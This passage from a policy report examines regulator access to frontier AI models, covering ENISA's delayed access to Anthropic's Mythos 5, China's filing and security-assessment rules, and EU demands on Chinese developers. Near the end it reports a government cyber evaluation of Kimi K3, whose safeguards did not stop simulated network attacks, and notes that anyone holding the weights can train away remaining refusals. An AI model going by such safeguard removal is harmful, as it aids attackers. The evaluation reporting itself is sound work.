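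Anthropic's offer followed a meeting with the Commission in San Francisco on 29 May. On 1 June, Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that the company was "set to" give ENISA access through Project Glasswing. The Commission spoke more cautiously that day of "potential future access", according to *EU has had productive meetings with Anthropic over possible future access* (Foo, 2026).

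Later reports presented the offer as access already granted. PYMNTS's *EU and White House Met on Anthropic Access Following Ban* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg story of 25 June, said Anthropic had given ENISA access at the start of June. *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, from the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, said the EU had negotiated an agreement in early June.

ENISA did not have access in June. Pulcini's *Cybersicurezza* reports that an ENISA spokesperson said around 10 June that Anthropic had made the offer on 31 May, but that ENISA had not yet used the model because the two sides still had to agree on terms. This is the best evidence available because it comes from the intended recipient and postdates the supposed handover. The 12 June order then cut off all foreign users. Hürriyet Daily News' *EU chief says Europe, US need to be 'strong partners in AI'* confirms that the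 EU was still in talks at that point. ENISA officials were due to meet Anthropic again in San Francisco on 18 June, while the model was switched off for everyone.

### ENISA's terms of access

On 10 September, Regnier confirmed that ENISA had received access to Mythos 5 and was testing it. ENISA may use the model only for defence, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. Techzine does not define this limit, and no other outlet is known to have reported it. The limit presumably allows ENISA to look for software flaws so they can be fixed, but not to attack systems.

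ENISA also lacks access to Mythos 5.1, the newer version. Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) cites an unnamed source as saying that UK AISI did not get that version either, so the restriction does not appear to be aimed at the EU.

The security terms are the least known. The EU had to set up a mechanism with suitable safeguards before Anthropic would open the model to ENISA, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. In *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, Pisonero Hernández quotes a source close to the talks who spoke of "an appropriate framework guaranteeing secure access". Neither side is known to have published that framework. It could simply limit access to a short list of named users on dedicated machines, or it could let Anthropic monitor everything ENISA does with the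 model. It is also unclear whether ENISA may pass its results to the AI Office, the term that matters most for regulation.

### What caused the delay

The wait had several stages, and the possible causes do not fit all of them equally well.

| Period in 2026 | Length | Known obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Early April to 31 May | About 8 weeks | Anthropic had made no offer |
| 31 May to 12 June | 12 days | Terms and security arrangements |
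| 12 June to 30 June | 18 days | The American licence requirement |
| 30 June to 10 September | 72 days | Unclear |

Anthropic's caution probably explains much of the first period. The company said that Mythos had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, and each additional user increases the risk of misuse or theft. But caution alone does not explain why Anthropic gave access to dozens of American organisations and UK AISI before ENISA. Project Glasswing eventually grew to about 200 organisations, including NATO. Anthropic may have considered ENISA less secure, less useful or less urgent, but outsiders do not know how it chose its partners.

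There is good evidence that ENISA lacked a secure environment in early June, when both ENISA and a source close to the talks said that the parties had yet to settle the conditions. The Commission does not seem to have had a plan ready either, since Regnier gave no specifics when Politico asked in May how it would protect a model that its staff could use. The February break-in hit the Commission's systems and not ENISA's, but it gave developers another reason to ask about security. Bloomberg also reports months of wrangling over the "type and scope" of access, so security was not the only open question. ENISA began testing before the secure platform it is building with the Commission was due, so it must have found another arrangement that satisfied Anthropic.

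The American order is the clearest cause of the delay during the 18 days it was in force, but it cannot explain the two months before that. It may also have caused part of the delay afterward. Bloomberg says that access for foreign institutions "remained in limbo" after Washington eased the restrictions, which is consistent with Anthropic's 30 June statement about its international partners. Virkkunen had personally raised the ban with the Trump administration. Nobody has said publicly whether American officials approved ENISA by name, or how long any approval took.

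### Why a developer might not want a regulator as a user

The reluctance that RUSI describes comes from the risk that a flaw found in a friendly trial could end up in a penalty case. A developer also has to think about precedent. If it had once let the AI Office test a model with the safeguards off, it would struggle to argue later that such access was unnecessary or too dangerous.

Companies also have reason to cooperate. A company that offers access can choose the model, the users and the conditions, whereas under Article 92 the Commission decides. This incentive grew stronger as August approached, when the AI Office would gain its enforcement powers. Regnier said in May that once the office had those powers, the Commission would "ensure to receive, if needed," access to Mythos.

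Neither Anthropic nor the Commission is known to have said that the delay was due to reluctance to give a regulator access. That explanation is inferred from who got access. UK AISI, which cannot impose fines, tested Mythos early. The AI Office's director, Lucilla Sioli, told the European Parliament on 6 May that the office had held discussions with Anthropic but that these had not led to access. Anthropic's eventual offer was for ENISA to have access.

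However, ENISA does not regulate general-purpose models either, so if Anthropic's main worry had been giving a regulator access, it should have been able to agree terms with ENISA quickly. Perhaps Anthropic feared that ENISA's findings would reach the AI Office, since it was negotiating with the Commission, which includes the AI Office. OpenAI faced the same regulator and still listed the AI Office as a possible user, although this exposed it to little scrutiny if the AI Office never logged in. Anthropic's reluctance to give a regulator access may have played some part, but the evidence for that is weaker than the evidence for the licence requirement or the dispute over terms.

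### Why ENISA's testing was not an AI Act evaluation

The Commission could not use its enforcement powers until 2 August, so both offers in the spring were voluntary. ENISA gained access to Mythos 5 after that date, but Regnier credited "constructive engagement with Anthropic". There is also no public sign of the formal decision that a demand under Article 92 requires.

Punto Informatico describes ENISA's testing as one of the first applications of Article 55 of the AI Act, which it wrongly says gives regulators the power to examine models directly. Article 55 sets out providers' duties, and Article 92 gives the Commission the power to examine models.

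Regnier's promise about August was also less certain than it sounded, because the AI Office cannot make a company offer a model in Europe, and in May Anthropic was limiting Mythos to a small group of partners. The AI Office had a stronger claim after 1 July, when Fable 5, the public version of the same model, went back on sale.

People who use a model for cybersecurity also need to know different things from people who evaluate it for compliance. If ENISA ran Mythos 5 on open-source software that many hospitals use, it would want to know how many real flaws the model finds, how many of its reports are false alarms and whether its suggested repairs work. An AI Office evaluator would want to know whether a criminal could get the same help from Fable 5, and whether Anthropic had foreseen that risk and done enough about it. ENISA would not need to answer either question to do its work.

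The European Commission says in its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the two kinds of testing require "different skills and resources". ENISA's terms could widen the gap, because an evaluator assessing the risk of cyberattacks has to try to make the model produce working attacks, and a strict reading of "defensive use" could forbid that.

ENISA's results could still help the AI Office decide what to ask, if Anthropic's terms allow ENISA to share them. In May, Sioli said that her office had analysed Mythos and found "significant capabilities", although it had no access to the model and presumably relied on published material. An ENISA report on what the model did in practice would give the AI Office firmer grounds for requesting information.

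### The July action plan

The Commission presented its action plan on 7 July, a week after Washington withdrew the licence requirement. In the plan, the Commission complained that access to advanced cyber models depends on company decisions, often made outside Europe, with little transparency about who qualifies. Its main answer was a "European Blueprint for structured access", guidance that it planned to write with ENISA by the end of 2026.

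The blueprint is meant to set access criteria for different kinds of organisation, such as EU institutions, national authorities, operators of critical infrastructure, security companies and researchers. It should also set security conditions for users and give eligible bodies a faster way to get access. Providers would tell the EU early about planned access programmes, and organisations that already had access to a model would share what they learned.

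The blueprint could prevent some of the delay that ENISA experienced. If the security conditions had existed in April, Anthropic and ENISA would not have had to work them out after the offer. But the European Commission states that the blueprint will create no new obligations for providers, so a company could still refuse access. The blueprint would also need to cover new versions of a model. Otherwise, ENISA could have to negotiate again after every update, as its lack of access to Mythos 5.1 suggests.

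The Commission also wants the blueprint to include contingency measures for cases in which a provider or "a third-country authority" withdraws access. That passage does not mention the June order, but the order is the obvious example. European planning cannot override an American licence requirement, but it can ensure that a hospital or power company knows which other model to use if it suddenly loses access. The Commission said it would also explore joint purchasing of access with member states, which might give European buyers more leverage over a company but would not help against US government restrictions.

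In a separate project under the plan, closer to the AI Office's work, the Commission wants to fund a European capacity for evaluating models before release, covering cybersecurity among other risks, because most of the leading third-party evaluators are based outside Europe. The European Commission's *Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the accompanying press release, gives 2027 as the expected start. The new evaluators would help providers meet their obligations under the AI Act and the Code of Practice, but would not certify that a model complies.

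The AI Office would still receive their findings, because the Code requires a provider to send it any available reports from outside evaluations along with the provider's own report on the model. This would give the AI Office independent evidence without a demand for access under Article 92. It could also make developers wary of the new evaluators, for the same reason RUSI gives for developers' wariness of the AI Office. The Code requires evaluators to be qualified and independent but not European, so a company could hire an American one, although the AI Office would be entitled to that report too.

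## China's filing and security assessment rules applied to foreign models

China's internet regulator reviews a generative AI service before the public can use it, whereas the AI Office usually examines a model after it has gone on sale. A foreign developer must therefore go through the Chinese review or stay out of the market, as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have done. Apple and Samsung, which sell phones in China, completed the review in July 2026 for the AI features on their devices.

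### What the Interim Measures require

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other regulators issued the Interim Measures for generative AI services on 10 July 2023, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2023). The Measures took effect that August, and the CAC still runs its filing system under them.

The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (AGORA's English translation, 2023) cover services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China, wherever the provider is based. They don't apply to organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. Han Kun Law Offices (2023) reads this exemption as covering research and internal applications. A model that a company uses only among its own staff therefore needs no filing, however capable it is.

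Article 4 requires providers to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and exclude content that, for example, incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Article 7 requires them to use training data and foundation models from lawful sources.

Article 17 requires providers of services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the state. The Measures don't define that phrase, but a chatbot that anyone can use almost certainly fits it. The filing works as a licence because companies have to complete it before they launch.

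Article 19 requires providers under inspection to explain to officials where their training data came from, what types of data they used, how they labelled it and how their algorithms work. They must also give "necessary technical, data, and other supports and assistance". Officials and outside assessors must keep trade secrets confidential.

If a service supplied from abroad breaks Chinese law, the CAC must, under Article 20, have other agencies take "technical measures" against it, which in practice means blocking it. China can do this even if the company has no staff or assets in the country, whereas the effect of an EU fine depends on the Commission's ability to collect it.

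For penalties, the Measures refer to other laws, including the Cybersecurity Law, rather than setting their own scale of fines. An amended Cybersecurity Law took effect in January 2026, according to Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). Where the other laws specify no penalty, officials can issue warnings, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service.

### How a company files

The company first has to work out which of two procedures applies. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice of 20 November, distinguishes filing from registration. A service normally has to file with the national CAC. An application that only calls a model already on file, through an API or otherwise, can register with the local cyberspace office. News reports often call both procedures "registration".

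The filing and the security assessment both start at the local office. Apple's subsidiary filed in Shanghai, where it is based. A foreign company with no Chinese subsidiary has no obvious office to apply to.

The Measures don't set out how to do the security assessment, but a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, has done so since 1 November 2025. The standard is meant to support filing and registration, according to *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The standard's drafters included Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, but no American developer.

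The "T" in the standard's number marks it as recommended rather than mandatory, and its assessment methods are in an appendix labelled "for reference". CSET doubts that officials can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so quickly. But a company seeking the CAC's clearance has little reason to ignore the state's published test.

The assessment needs three kinds of material:

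- Records of the training data, including licences for open datasets, contracts for purchased data, and the time and source of anything the company collected itself.
- Technical documents and logs, such as training records, security audits and the results of checks for backdoors.
- A library of at least 10,000 forbidden or sensitive keywords and several banks of test questions.

Once the national CAC accepts the filing, it publishes the name of the service. The company must then display the model's name and filing number in the product. Under the standard, the company should repeat the assessment in-house after an important update.

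By 31 October 2026, the date of the latest official count, 1,245 services had completed a filing and 955 applications had registered. The CAC added 133 of those filings and 224 of the registrations in September and October. At the end of 2025, the totals were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Companies completed 497 filings in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 446 in all of 2025.

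ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) notes that these totals are not counts of models or of companies. Alibaba, for example, has separate filings for its Qwen language model and its Wanxiang image generator. The totals also don't separate foreign companies from Chinese ones.

### How the tests are built and scored

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight concern political and other forbidden content, and nine concern discrimination. The rest cover commercial violations, harm to other people's rights, and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

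Whoever runs the assessment needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions that try to draw out such content. It must include 50 questions for each of the 17 political and discrimination risks and 20 for each of the other 14:

17 × 50 + 14 × 20 = 1,130.

The standard does not specify topics for the other 870 questions. The questions must cover every language and type of output the service offers and be updated at least once a month.

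Two more question banks, each with at least 500 questions, test when the model refuses. One contains questions it should refuse, and the other contains questions it should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs". A developer therefore can't pass by teaching its model to avoid the subject of China.

| Check | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
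| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96 per cent acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10 per cent of each type | 98 per cent acceptable |
| Answers to risky questions | 1,000 questions by hand and 1,000 by software | 90 per cent acceptable |
| Questions to refuse | 300 questions | At least 95 per cent refused |
| Questions to answer | 300 questions | At most 5 per cent refused |

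In the smallest sample allowed, the model can give no more than 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000. It must refuse at least 285 of the 300 forbidden questions and may refuse no more than 15 of the 300 permitted ones.

The standard applies the 90 per cent mark to the model's unprocessed output, so a company can't meet it by adding a filter that deletes bad answers afterwards. An American developer would probably have to retrain its model on Chinese political content and maintain that version separately from the one it sells everywhere else.

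None of the 31 risks is specifically about cyberattacks or biological weapons, which are central to American and British government testing. A model that is excellent at hacking could therefore pass the Chinese assessment, while a fairly harmless model could fail because of an answer about history.

### What officials get to see

Neither the Measures nor the standard's requirements mention handing over model weights. An assessor following the standard reads documents, samples the training data, interviews staff and queries the service. Source code isn't on the list of things to hand over either, though the assessor looks for records showing that the company has audited its own code.

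Officials could try to interpret the duty to provide "technical, data, and other" assistance in Article 19 as covering model weights. The article requires only "necessary" assistance, and it's hard to see why checking a chatbot's political answers would require a copy of the model. But a foreign company that wants to stay in the market might not want to dispute the officials' interpretation.

The training data is the more sensitive part of the procedure because developers closely guard its make-up, which rivals could learn from. To draw 4,000 random items of each type, an assessor needs access to the whole collection or has to trust the company to draw the sample. The standard also allows foreign data only in a "reasonable" combination with Chinese data but gives no ratio, which leaves officials plenty of discretion over a model trained mostly on English text.

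A foreign model's weights may end up in China. Chinese rules require AI providers to use local data centres and process data inside the country, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Apple AI tools come to China after two-year delay*. A foreign company that runs its model there therefore has to put a working copy on servers in China. If the model runs on phones, each customer's phone also holds a copy. Encryption can make these copies harder to extract, but they are still within the Chinese state's physical reach.

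### Serving Chinese users directly

The Measures would not bar OpenAI from offering ChatGPT in China under its own name just because it is a foreign company. Article 23 only requires foreign investors to follow the laws on foreign investment, and Apple's filing shows that a foreign-owned subsidiary can complete the filing process. OpenAI would need a local company, servers in China, a model that passes the political tests, and training data records that satisfy the assessor.

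The record-keeping requirement might be the hardest to meet. For data that a company collected itself, the standard requires the assessor to check at least 1,000 items, and every one must have a collection record. The assessor then checks another 100 for material whose owners had forbidden collection, for example through the file that tells web crawlers not to collect it. A single such item is enough to fail. A developer that gathered its data years ago, without this standard in mind, may be unable to produce the records.

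No American frontier developer is publicly known to have tried.

### Offering a foreign model through a Chinese partner

A partner in China would solve the local office problem but little else. The Measures treat a company that offers generative AI through an API as a provider, and the easier registration procedure is open only to applications whose underlying model is already on file. Claude isn't known to be on file, so a Shanghai company that built a homework assistant on it, for example, would have to complete a full filing, which would require Anthropic's training records. The company would also have to name the model in its product, making its use of Claude hard to hide.

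Apple rebuilt Siri, its voice assistant, with Google's Gemini models. This new version is the best-documented example of a foreign model that has not reached China. Gurman (2026) reported in *Apple prepares to debut first AI features in China in December* that it isn't part of the Chinese launch of Apple's AI features, and that Apple's executives don't expect it there soon.

A Chinese company can download a foreign open-weight model, retrain it and file the result as its own service without the original developer's help. Some filed services may therefore be based on foreign models, but the published totals would not show this.

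### Apple's filing and the question of whose model it covers

Apple's case involves a foreign product, a Chinese model and, apparently, an Apple model. Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for phones and computers, came out in the United States in autumn 2024. For China, Apple reportedly talked to Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent. Alibaba's chairman confirmed in February 2025 that Apple had chosen his company.

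The approval took much longer than Apple had hoped. According to Gurman, Apple expected to launch in May 2025, then at the end of that year, then in spring 2026, and learned little from the government in the meantime. UDN's *蘋果AI進入大陸有譜？* dates the completed filing to 8 July 2026.

The digits of the filing number in etnet's *【ＡＩ】蘋果多款國行版iPhone新增大模型備案編號，包括Apple智能、通義萬相、通義千問* (2026) begin with 20250616. If that is the date Shanghai accepted the application, the procedure took almost 13 months.

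Even then, Apple couldn't launch straight away. It held further talks with the industry ministry and received new permits for its phones on 29 September. Developers got a trial version on 4 November. On 9 November, Shanghai's regulator announced that the service was also registered for tablets and laptops, according to *Apple Intelligence AI service registers with Chinese regulator* (2026). Apple planned the public release for December.

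Features that require a more powerful model use Alibaba's Qwen. An ninh Thủ đô's *Apple Intelligence sắp vào Trung Quốc* reports that Apple's software asks users for permission before it sends a question, picture or document to Qwen, and that Alibaba has promised not to train its models on this material.

Apple also had to make concessions that go beyond the standard. Gurman reports that Apple and Alibaba developed safeguards, including a filter that lets the government approve continuing updates to the models. The standard only calls for an in-house assessment after an important update. For models that run on a device, it also calls for a keyword check on the output and safety logs that the device can upload or export. If Gurman's anonymous sources are right, the published rules understate what a foreign company may have to accept. Apple also left out its own image-generation tools to comply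 with regulations.

Reuters reported in August, citing three unnamed people, that Apple had trained a language model specifically for China with Alibaba's help. According to The Indian Express' *Apple trains its own AI model for China market with Alibaba’s support*, this would make Apple the first foreign company with Beijing's approval to offer a proprietary model. Apple Intelligence has a separate filing number from Alibaba's models, which supports the report. So does Apple's national filing, since an application that only called Qwen could apparently have registered locally. But every phone maker in the July announcement made a national filing, so the CAC may simply handle all AI that runs on phones this way.

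The claim to be first is less certain. Yesky's *苹果华为三星等品牌7款手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案* lists seven services in that announcement, including Samsung's Galaxy AI. If Galaxy AI runs on Samsung's own model, Samsung would be tied for first. The CAC files services, and the list doesn't show who trained the model behind each one.

A foreign-developed model has probably completed a filing, but Apple made that model for China with a Chinese company's support, apparently to handle everyday tasks while Qwen handles the heavier ones. There is no public evidence that a foreign frontier model has completed a filing. The three phone services that the CAC added in September all came from Chinese companies (Honor, Xiaomi and StepFun), according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】網信辦：新增3款手機端生成式AI服務備案，適用榮耀、小米、階躍手機* (2026).

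### Barriers on the American side

The news agency AFP reported in November 2026 that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic either ban users in China or restrict their access. OpenAI began blocking access to its API from China in July 2024. Anthropic went further in September 2025 and barred companies more than 50 per cent owned by firms from China or other countries it doesn't serve, even if they operate elsewhere. It argued that Chinese law can compel such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services.

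Export law adds to these bans but isn't the reason for them. OpenAI imposed its block six months before the United States first controlled exports of model weights. That control is now gone, so a company putting its weights on a server in Shanghai might not need a licence for them, unless military or intelligence users were involved or the Commerce Department sent it an is-informed letter.

Chips are a more immediate problem. Serving a frontier model to millions of people takes many advanced processors, and the United States requires a licence to export those to China. The developer could adapt its model to Chinese chips, but that would take a lot of work and might make the service slower or more expensive.

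### Which barrier matters most

American frontier developers ban users in China themselves, so they don't submit filings for the CAC to review. Those bans would keep Claude and ChatGPT out even if China abolished the Interim Measures. The reasons for the bans are probably partly commercial. A developer that expects to fail the Chinese review, or expects the authorities to block its service later, gives up little by banning Chinese users and gains goodwill in Washington.

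More than 700 million people in China used generative AI by the end of June 2026, according to ABC Color. Lack of interest alone would be an odd reason for three competing companies to ignore a market that large.

If the companies lifted their bans, China's content rules would probably be a bigger obstacle than the filing procedure. More than 1,200 services have completed a filing, so a company willing to meet the conditions can manage the paperwork. Foreign developers would find the political conditions harder to meet than their Chinese competitors do, because they would have to train a separate model to give answers the Chinese government accepts and then defend that decision at home. AFP considers them unlikely to get clearance in any case.

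Apple's experience helps separate the effects of Chinese regulation from those of companies' own bans, because Apple wanted to launch in China and had no such ban. Chinese regulation still delayed its launch and left it without several features. An analyst at the research firm iiMedia blamed the delay on "compliance costs" rather than slow engineering. Apple could justify those costs because it already has more than 110 million phones in China that can run the software, whereas a company that sells only access to a model has no such business to protect.

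Regulation was only one cause of the two-year delay. AFP also cites the unavailability in China of the Google and OpenAI models Apple uses elsewhere. It's impossible to tell how much sooner Apple would have launched with ChatGPT, or whether the CAC would have accepted ChatGPT at all. A filing by a European developer such as Mistral AI would be a better test of the Chinese rules, because Mistral could submit its own model without an American developer's consent. Mistral is not publicly known to have filed.

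## European demands on Chinese model providers

A Chinese developer with users in Europe must give the AI Office the same documents and access as an American one. But Chinese law restricts what companies may give foreign authorities, so the developer probably needs its government's approval before it can comply fully. Many leading Chinese developers publish their weights, so the AI Office can download and test those models without asking the developer, which it can't do with OpenAI's and Anthropic's closed models.

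### The Data Security Law

China's Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, is the most direct obstacle. Article 36 bars organisations and individuals in China from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without approval from the Chinese authorities. The law defines data as any record of information, so test reports and incident logs count as well as training data.

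The law doesn't define "law enforcement body". The Chinese term, *zhifa jigou*, normally includes agencies that investigate and fine companies, and the AI Office does both. Article 36 therefore almost certainly covers an AI Office request for information if the company stores that information in China.

China's approval rule for data stored in the country doesn't cover records kept elsewhere. The AI Act requires a foreign provider's authorised representative to keep a copy of the technical documentation, and the rule doesn't apply to a copy already in Brussels. Chinese officials might still object if a company sent files to its representative just to avoid needing approval.

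Getting approval could be difficult. The law requires the authorities to handle foreign requests under treaties or on the basis of reciprocity, but it doesn't name the office a company should apply to or set a deadline. A company that answers without approval can be fined up to 5 million yuan (roughly €600,000) in serious cases. That is far below the AI Act's ceiling of at least €15 million, but Chinese officials can also suspend the company's business or revoke its licence.

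Chinese officials have investigated AI developers over data sent abroad. The Standard's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI face Beijing's probe over potential data leaks*, citing The Information, says China's internet regulator sent officials to both companies in 2026. The regulator suspected the companies of passing users' prompts, some containing military or police information, to Anthropic's Claude.

### Secrecy and counter-espionage law

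China's State Secrets Law, revised in 2024, forbids sending state secrets abroad. It applies to an AI Office request only if the response would contain state secrets. The records of an ordinary commercial model mostly would not contain any, but a developer that has also worked for the army or the police might have trouble separating the files from that work from its commercial records.

The Counter-Espionage Law is vaguer. Since its 2023 revision, espionage has included illegally supplying foreign organisations with documents or data "related to national security and interests". A prosecution over an answer about copyright would be strange, but one over a detailed account of a model's hacking abilities is more plausible. Neither law clearly covers an AI Office request, but the employees who prepare the answer could face prison if they misjudge what they can disclose, so they have reason to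 leave things out.

### The 2026 rules against foreign jurisdiction

In April 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued regulations against the "unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction" of foreign states. Xinhua's *China issues rules on countermeasures against foreign states' unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2026) reports that the regulations define this as measures that violate international law and harm China's interests or the rights of its citizens and organisations. According to White & Case's *China issues new countering improper extraterritorial jurisdiction regulations*, the definition can cover enforcement actions as well as laws.

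These regulations might not affect an AI Office request, because the Chinese government must first identify a particular foreign measure as improper. It can then use tools such as "anti-enforcement injunctions" and a "malicious entity list", according to China Justice Observer's *China Promulgates Regulations to Systematize Framework Against Foreign Extraterritorial Overreach* (2026).

China's Justice Ministry announced on 19 August 2026 that the EU had exercised improper jurisdiction in its investigation of the retailer JD.com, according to a weekly trade bulletin from Shenzhen's commerce promotion centre (2026). The ministry objected to the cross-border methods the EU had used on Chinese entities under its Foreign Subsidies Regulation, a law on companies that receive aid from foreign states. The AI Office sent its first questionnaire later that month. As of early December, the ministry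 isn't publicly known to have made a similar finding about the AI Act.

China also has blocking rules from 2021, but they don't fit the AI Office's requests well. Paul Hastings' *China expands legal toolkit to counter foreign extraterritorial jurisdiction* explains that the rules concern foreign measures that stop Chinese companies from doing business with parties in third countries. The AI Office, by contrast, asks about a company's own business in Europe.

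### Technology export controls

On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the catalogue of technologies whose export China bans or licenses. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), companies would need a licence to export the core technology of a large model, including its weights, source code and architecture design. A model would fall under the rule if it met any one of three tests:

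- its training took at least 10^26 operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, usage or safety.

ChinaTalk reports that the largest Chinese models took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train. That is twice the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk but a fifth of the proposed Chinese threshold. The parameter test matters more for now, and four Chinese models, including Kimi K3, meet it.

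The consultation closed on 15 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the changes as a proposal on 3 December. But companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since 16 October. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) explains that they must register before they transfer ownership abroad, license technology for use abroad (including model weights) or come under foreign control. The ministry can require registration in other cases.

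China's regulations on technology trade define an export as a transfer through trade, investment or economic and technical cooperation. A regulator's compulsory demand fits none of those well, so the export rules might not cover one, even if the draft becomes law unchanged. A confidential test report for the AI Office is not a licence, but sending source code or weights to Brussels for officials to run would be closer to one. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) calls the range of activities that companies must register "unsettled", so a cautious company would ask before handing anything over.

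The draft could also make it riskier for companies to answer questions about training data. It would ban exports of models trained on "core data", China's most sensitive category, and require licences for many trained on "important data". If a company needed approval under the Data Security Law to answer the AI Office, Chinese officials could read its list of training sources first and discover that the model needed an export licence.

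API access is much simpler under the Chinese draft than it was under the American order of June. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that, according to a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, the restrictions would not cover foreign use through APIs, websites or apps. If so, the AI Office could test a closed Chinese model over a network without a Chinese export licence.

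### How Chinese developers have answered

The best-documented responses by Chinese providers to European demands come from DeepSeek's data protection disputes. In January 2025 the Italian data protection authority asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected and whether it used that data to train its models. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority found the reply insufficient and ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data.

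In May 2025 Meike Kamp, Berlin's data protection commissioner, asked DeepSeek to meet the EU's rules on sending personal data abroad or withdraw its app. DeepSeek did not comply, according to Asia Financial's *Germany Tells Apple, Google*, so in June she asked Apple and Google to remove the app from their German stores. Kamp said the company had not convincingly shown that German users' data were as well protected in China as in the EU.

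DeepSeek isn't known to have cited Chinese secrecy law in either case. It was more cooperative with Italy's competition authority, which closed a separate case in January 2026 after the company committed to clearer warnings about false answers. Such warnings are easy to add and don't require sending files out of China.

Much less is known about the AI Office's requests. The demands on the Chinese companies were binding, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), but Commissioner Virkkunen has not said what those companies sent or left out. A developer in Beijing or Hangzhou that answered in full presumably obtained approval, drew on files outside China or took a legal risk, but the public record doesn't show which.

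### What a regulator can learn from published weights

Two EU bodies already test Chinese models without the developers' help. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, runs open-weight models on its own protected computers, according to LB.ua's *У Європі дослідники з кібербезпеки тестують китайські моделі штучного інтелекту* (2026), which relays a Politico report. A spokesman said the centre had held no talks with the developers about special access or licences. ENISA, which had to wait months for access to Mythos 5, is also testing several Chinese models.

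The Joint Research Centre describes its work as a scientific comparison that includes American and European models, so this is not enforcement of the AI Act. But the AI Office could download the same files. It would need substantial hardware for the largest ones. Stored at 4 bits per parameter, the weights of Kimi K3 take up

2.8 × 10^12 × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 terabytes,

which would fill about ten of Nvidia's H200 chips before the model had answered a single question.

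*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is a useful example of what outside testing can find. The two institutes published it on 23 July, a week after Moonshot AI launched the model and four days before the deadline for releasing its weights. They therefore apparently tested a hosted version, and they say the hosting setup limited them to a selection of tests.

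ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn a known flaw in browser software into a working attack. The model also earns credit for intermediate steps, such as causing a crash or reading memory it shouldn't be able to reach. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, while GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model a month earlier, scored 24 per cent.

The institutes also had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. It reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

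UK AISI and CAISI call these results preliminary. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had built in a route to the end. The estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability is based only on ExploitBench, so it has a wide margin of error.

Moonshot has since released the weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. A regulator can now repeat the tests on its own machines, study the model's internal activity and train away any remaining refusals. A criminal could do the same, so the July results may understate what somebody could do with the model.

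Published weights are good evidence of how dangerous a model is, but they leave out most of what the AI Office would need to judge Moonshot. In particular, they are poor evidence of whether the company assessed and reduced the danger before release. Testers can sometimes prove that a passage was in the training data by making the model recite it, but they can't recover the full list of training data. They also can't see Moonshot's internal tests, incident records or unreleased models. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Moonshot warns in its release notes that Kimi K3 may make unexpected decisions when instructions are ambiguous. The AI Office would have to ask Moonshot which tests led to that warning and what the company did about the results.

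### Whether China will keep its strongest weights at home

As of early December 2026, China is not publicly known to have banned the release of any model's weights, but its officials have considered limits. In May, legal scholars proposed restricting the most powerful models to China or not releasing them, and a Supreme People's Court journal published their conclusions, according to Quartz (2026). The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reported in July that the authorities had discussed export limits at meetings involving Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, the developer of GLM.

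The October draft is milder. It excludes technology that is already public, and The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that open-source exports would get streamlined treatment, such as automatic licences. DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October. Stan's *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (2026) reports that the account linked to CCTV said AI companies could continue commercialising "as usual".

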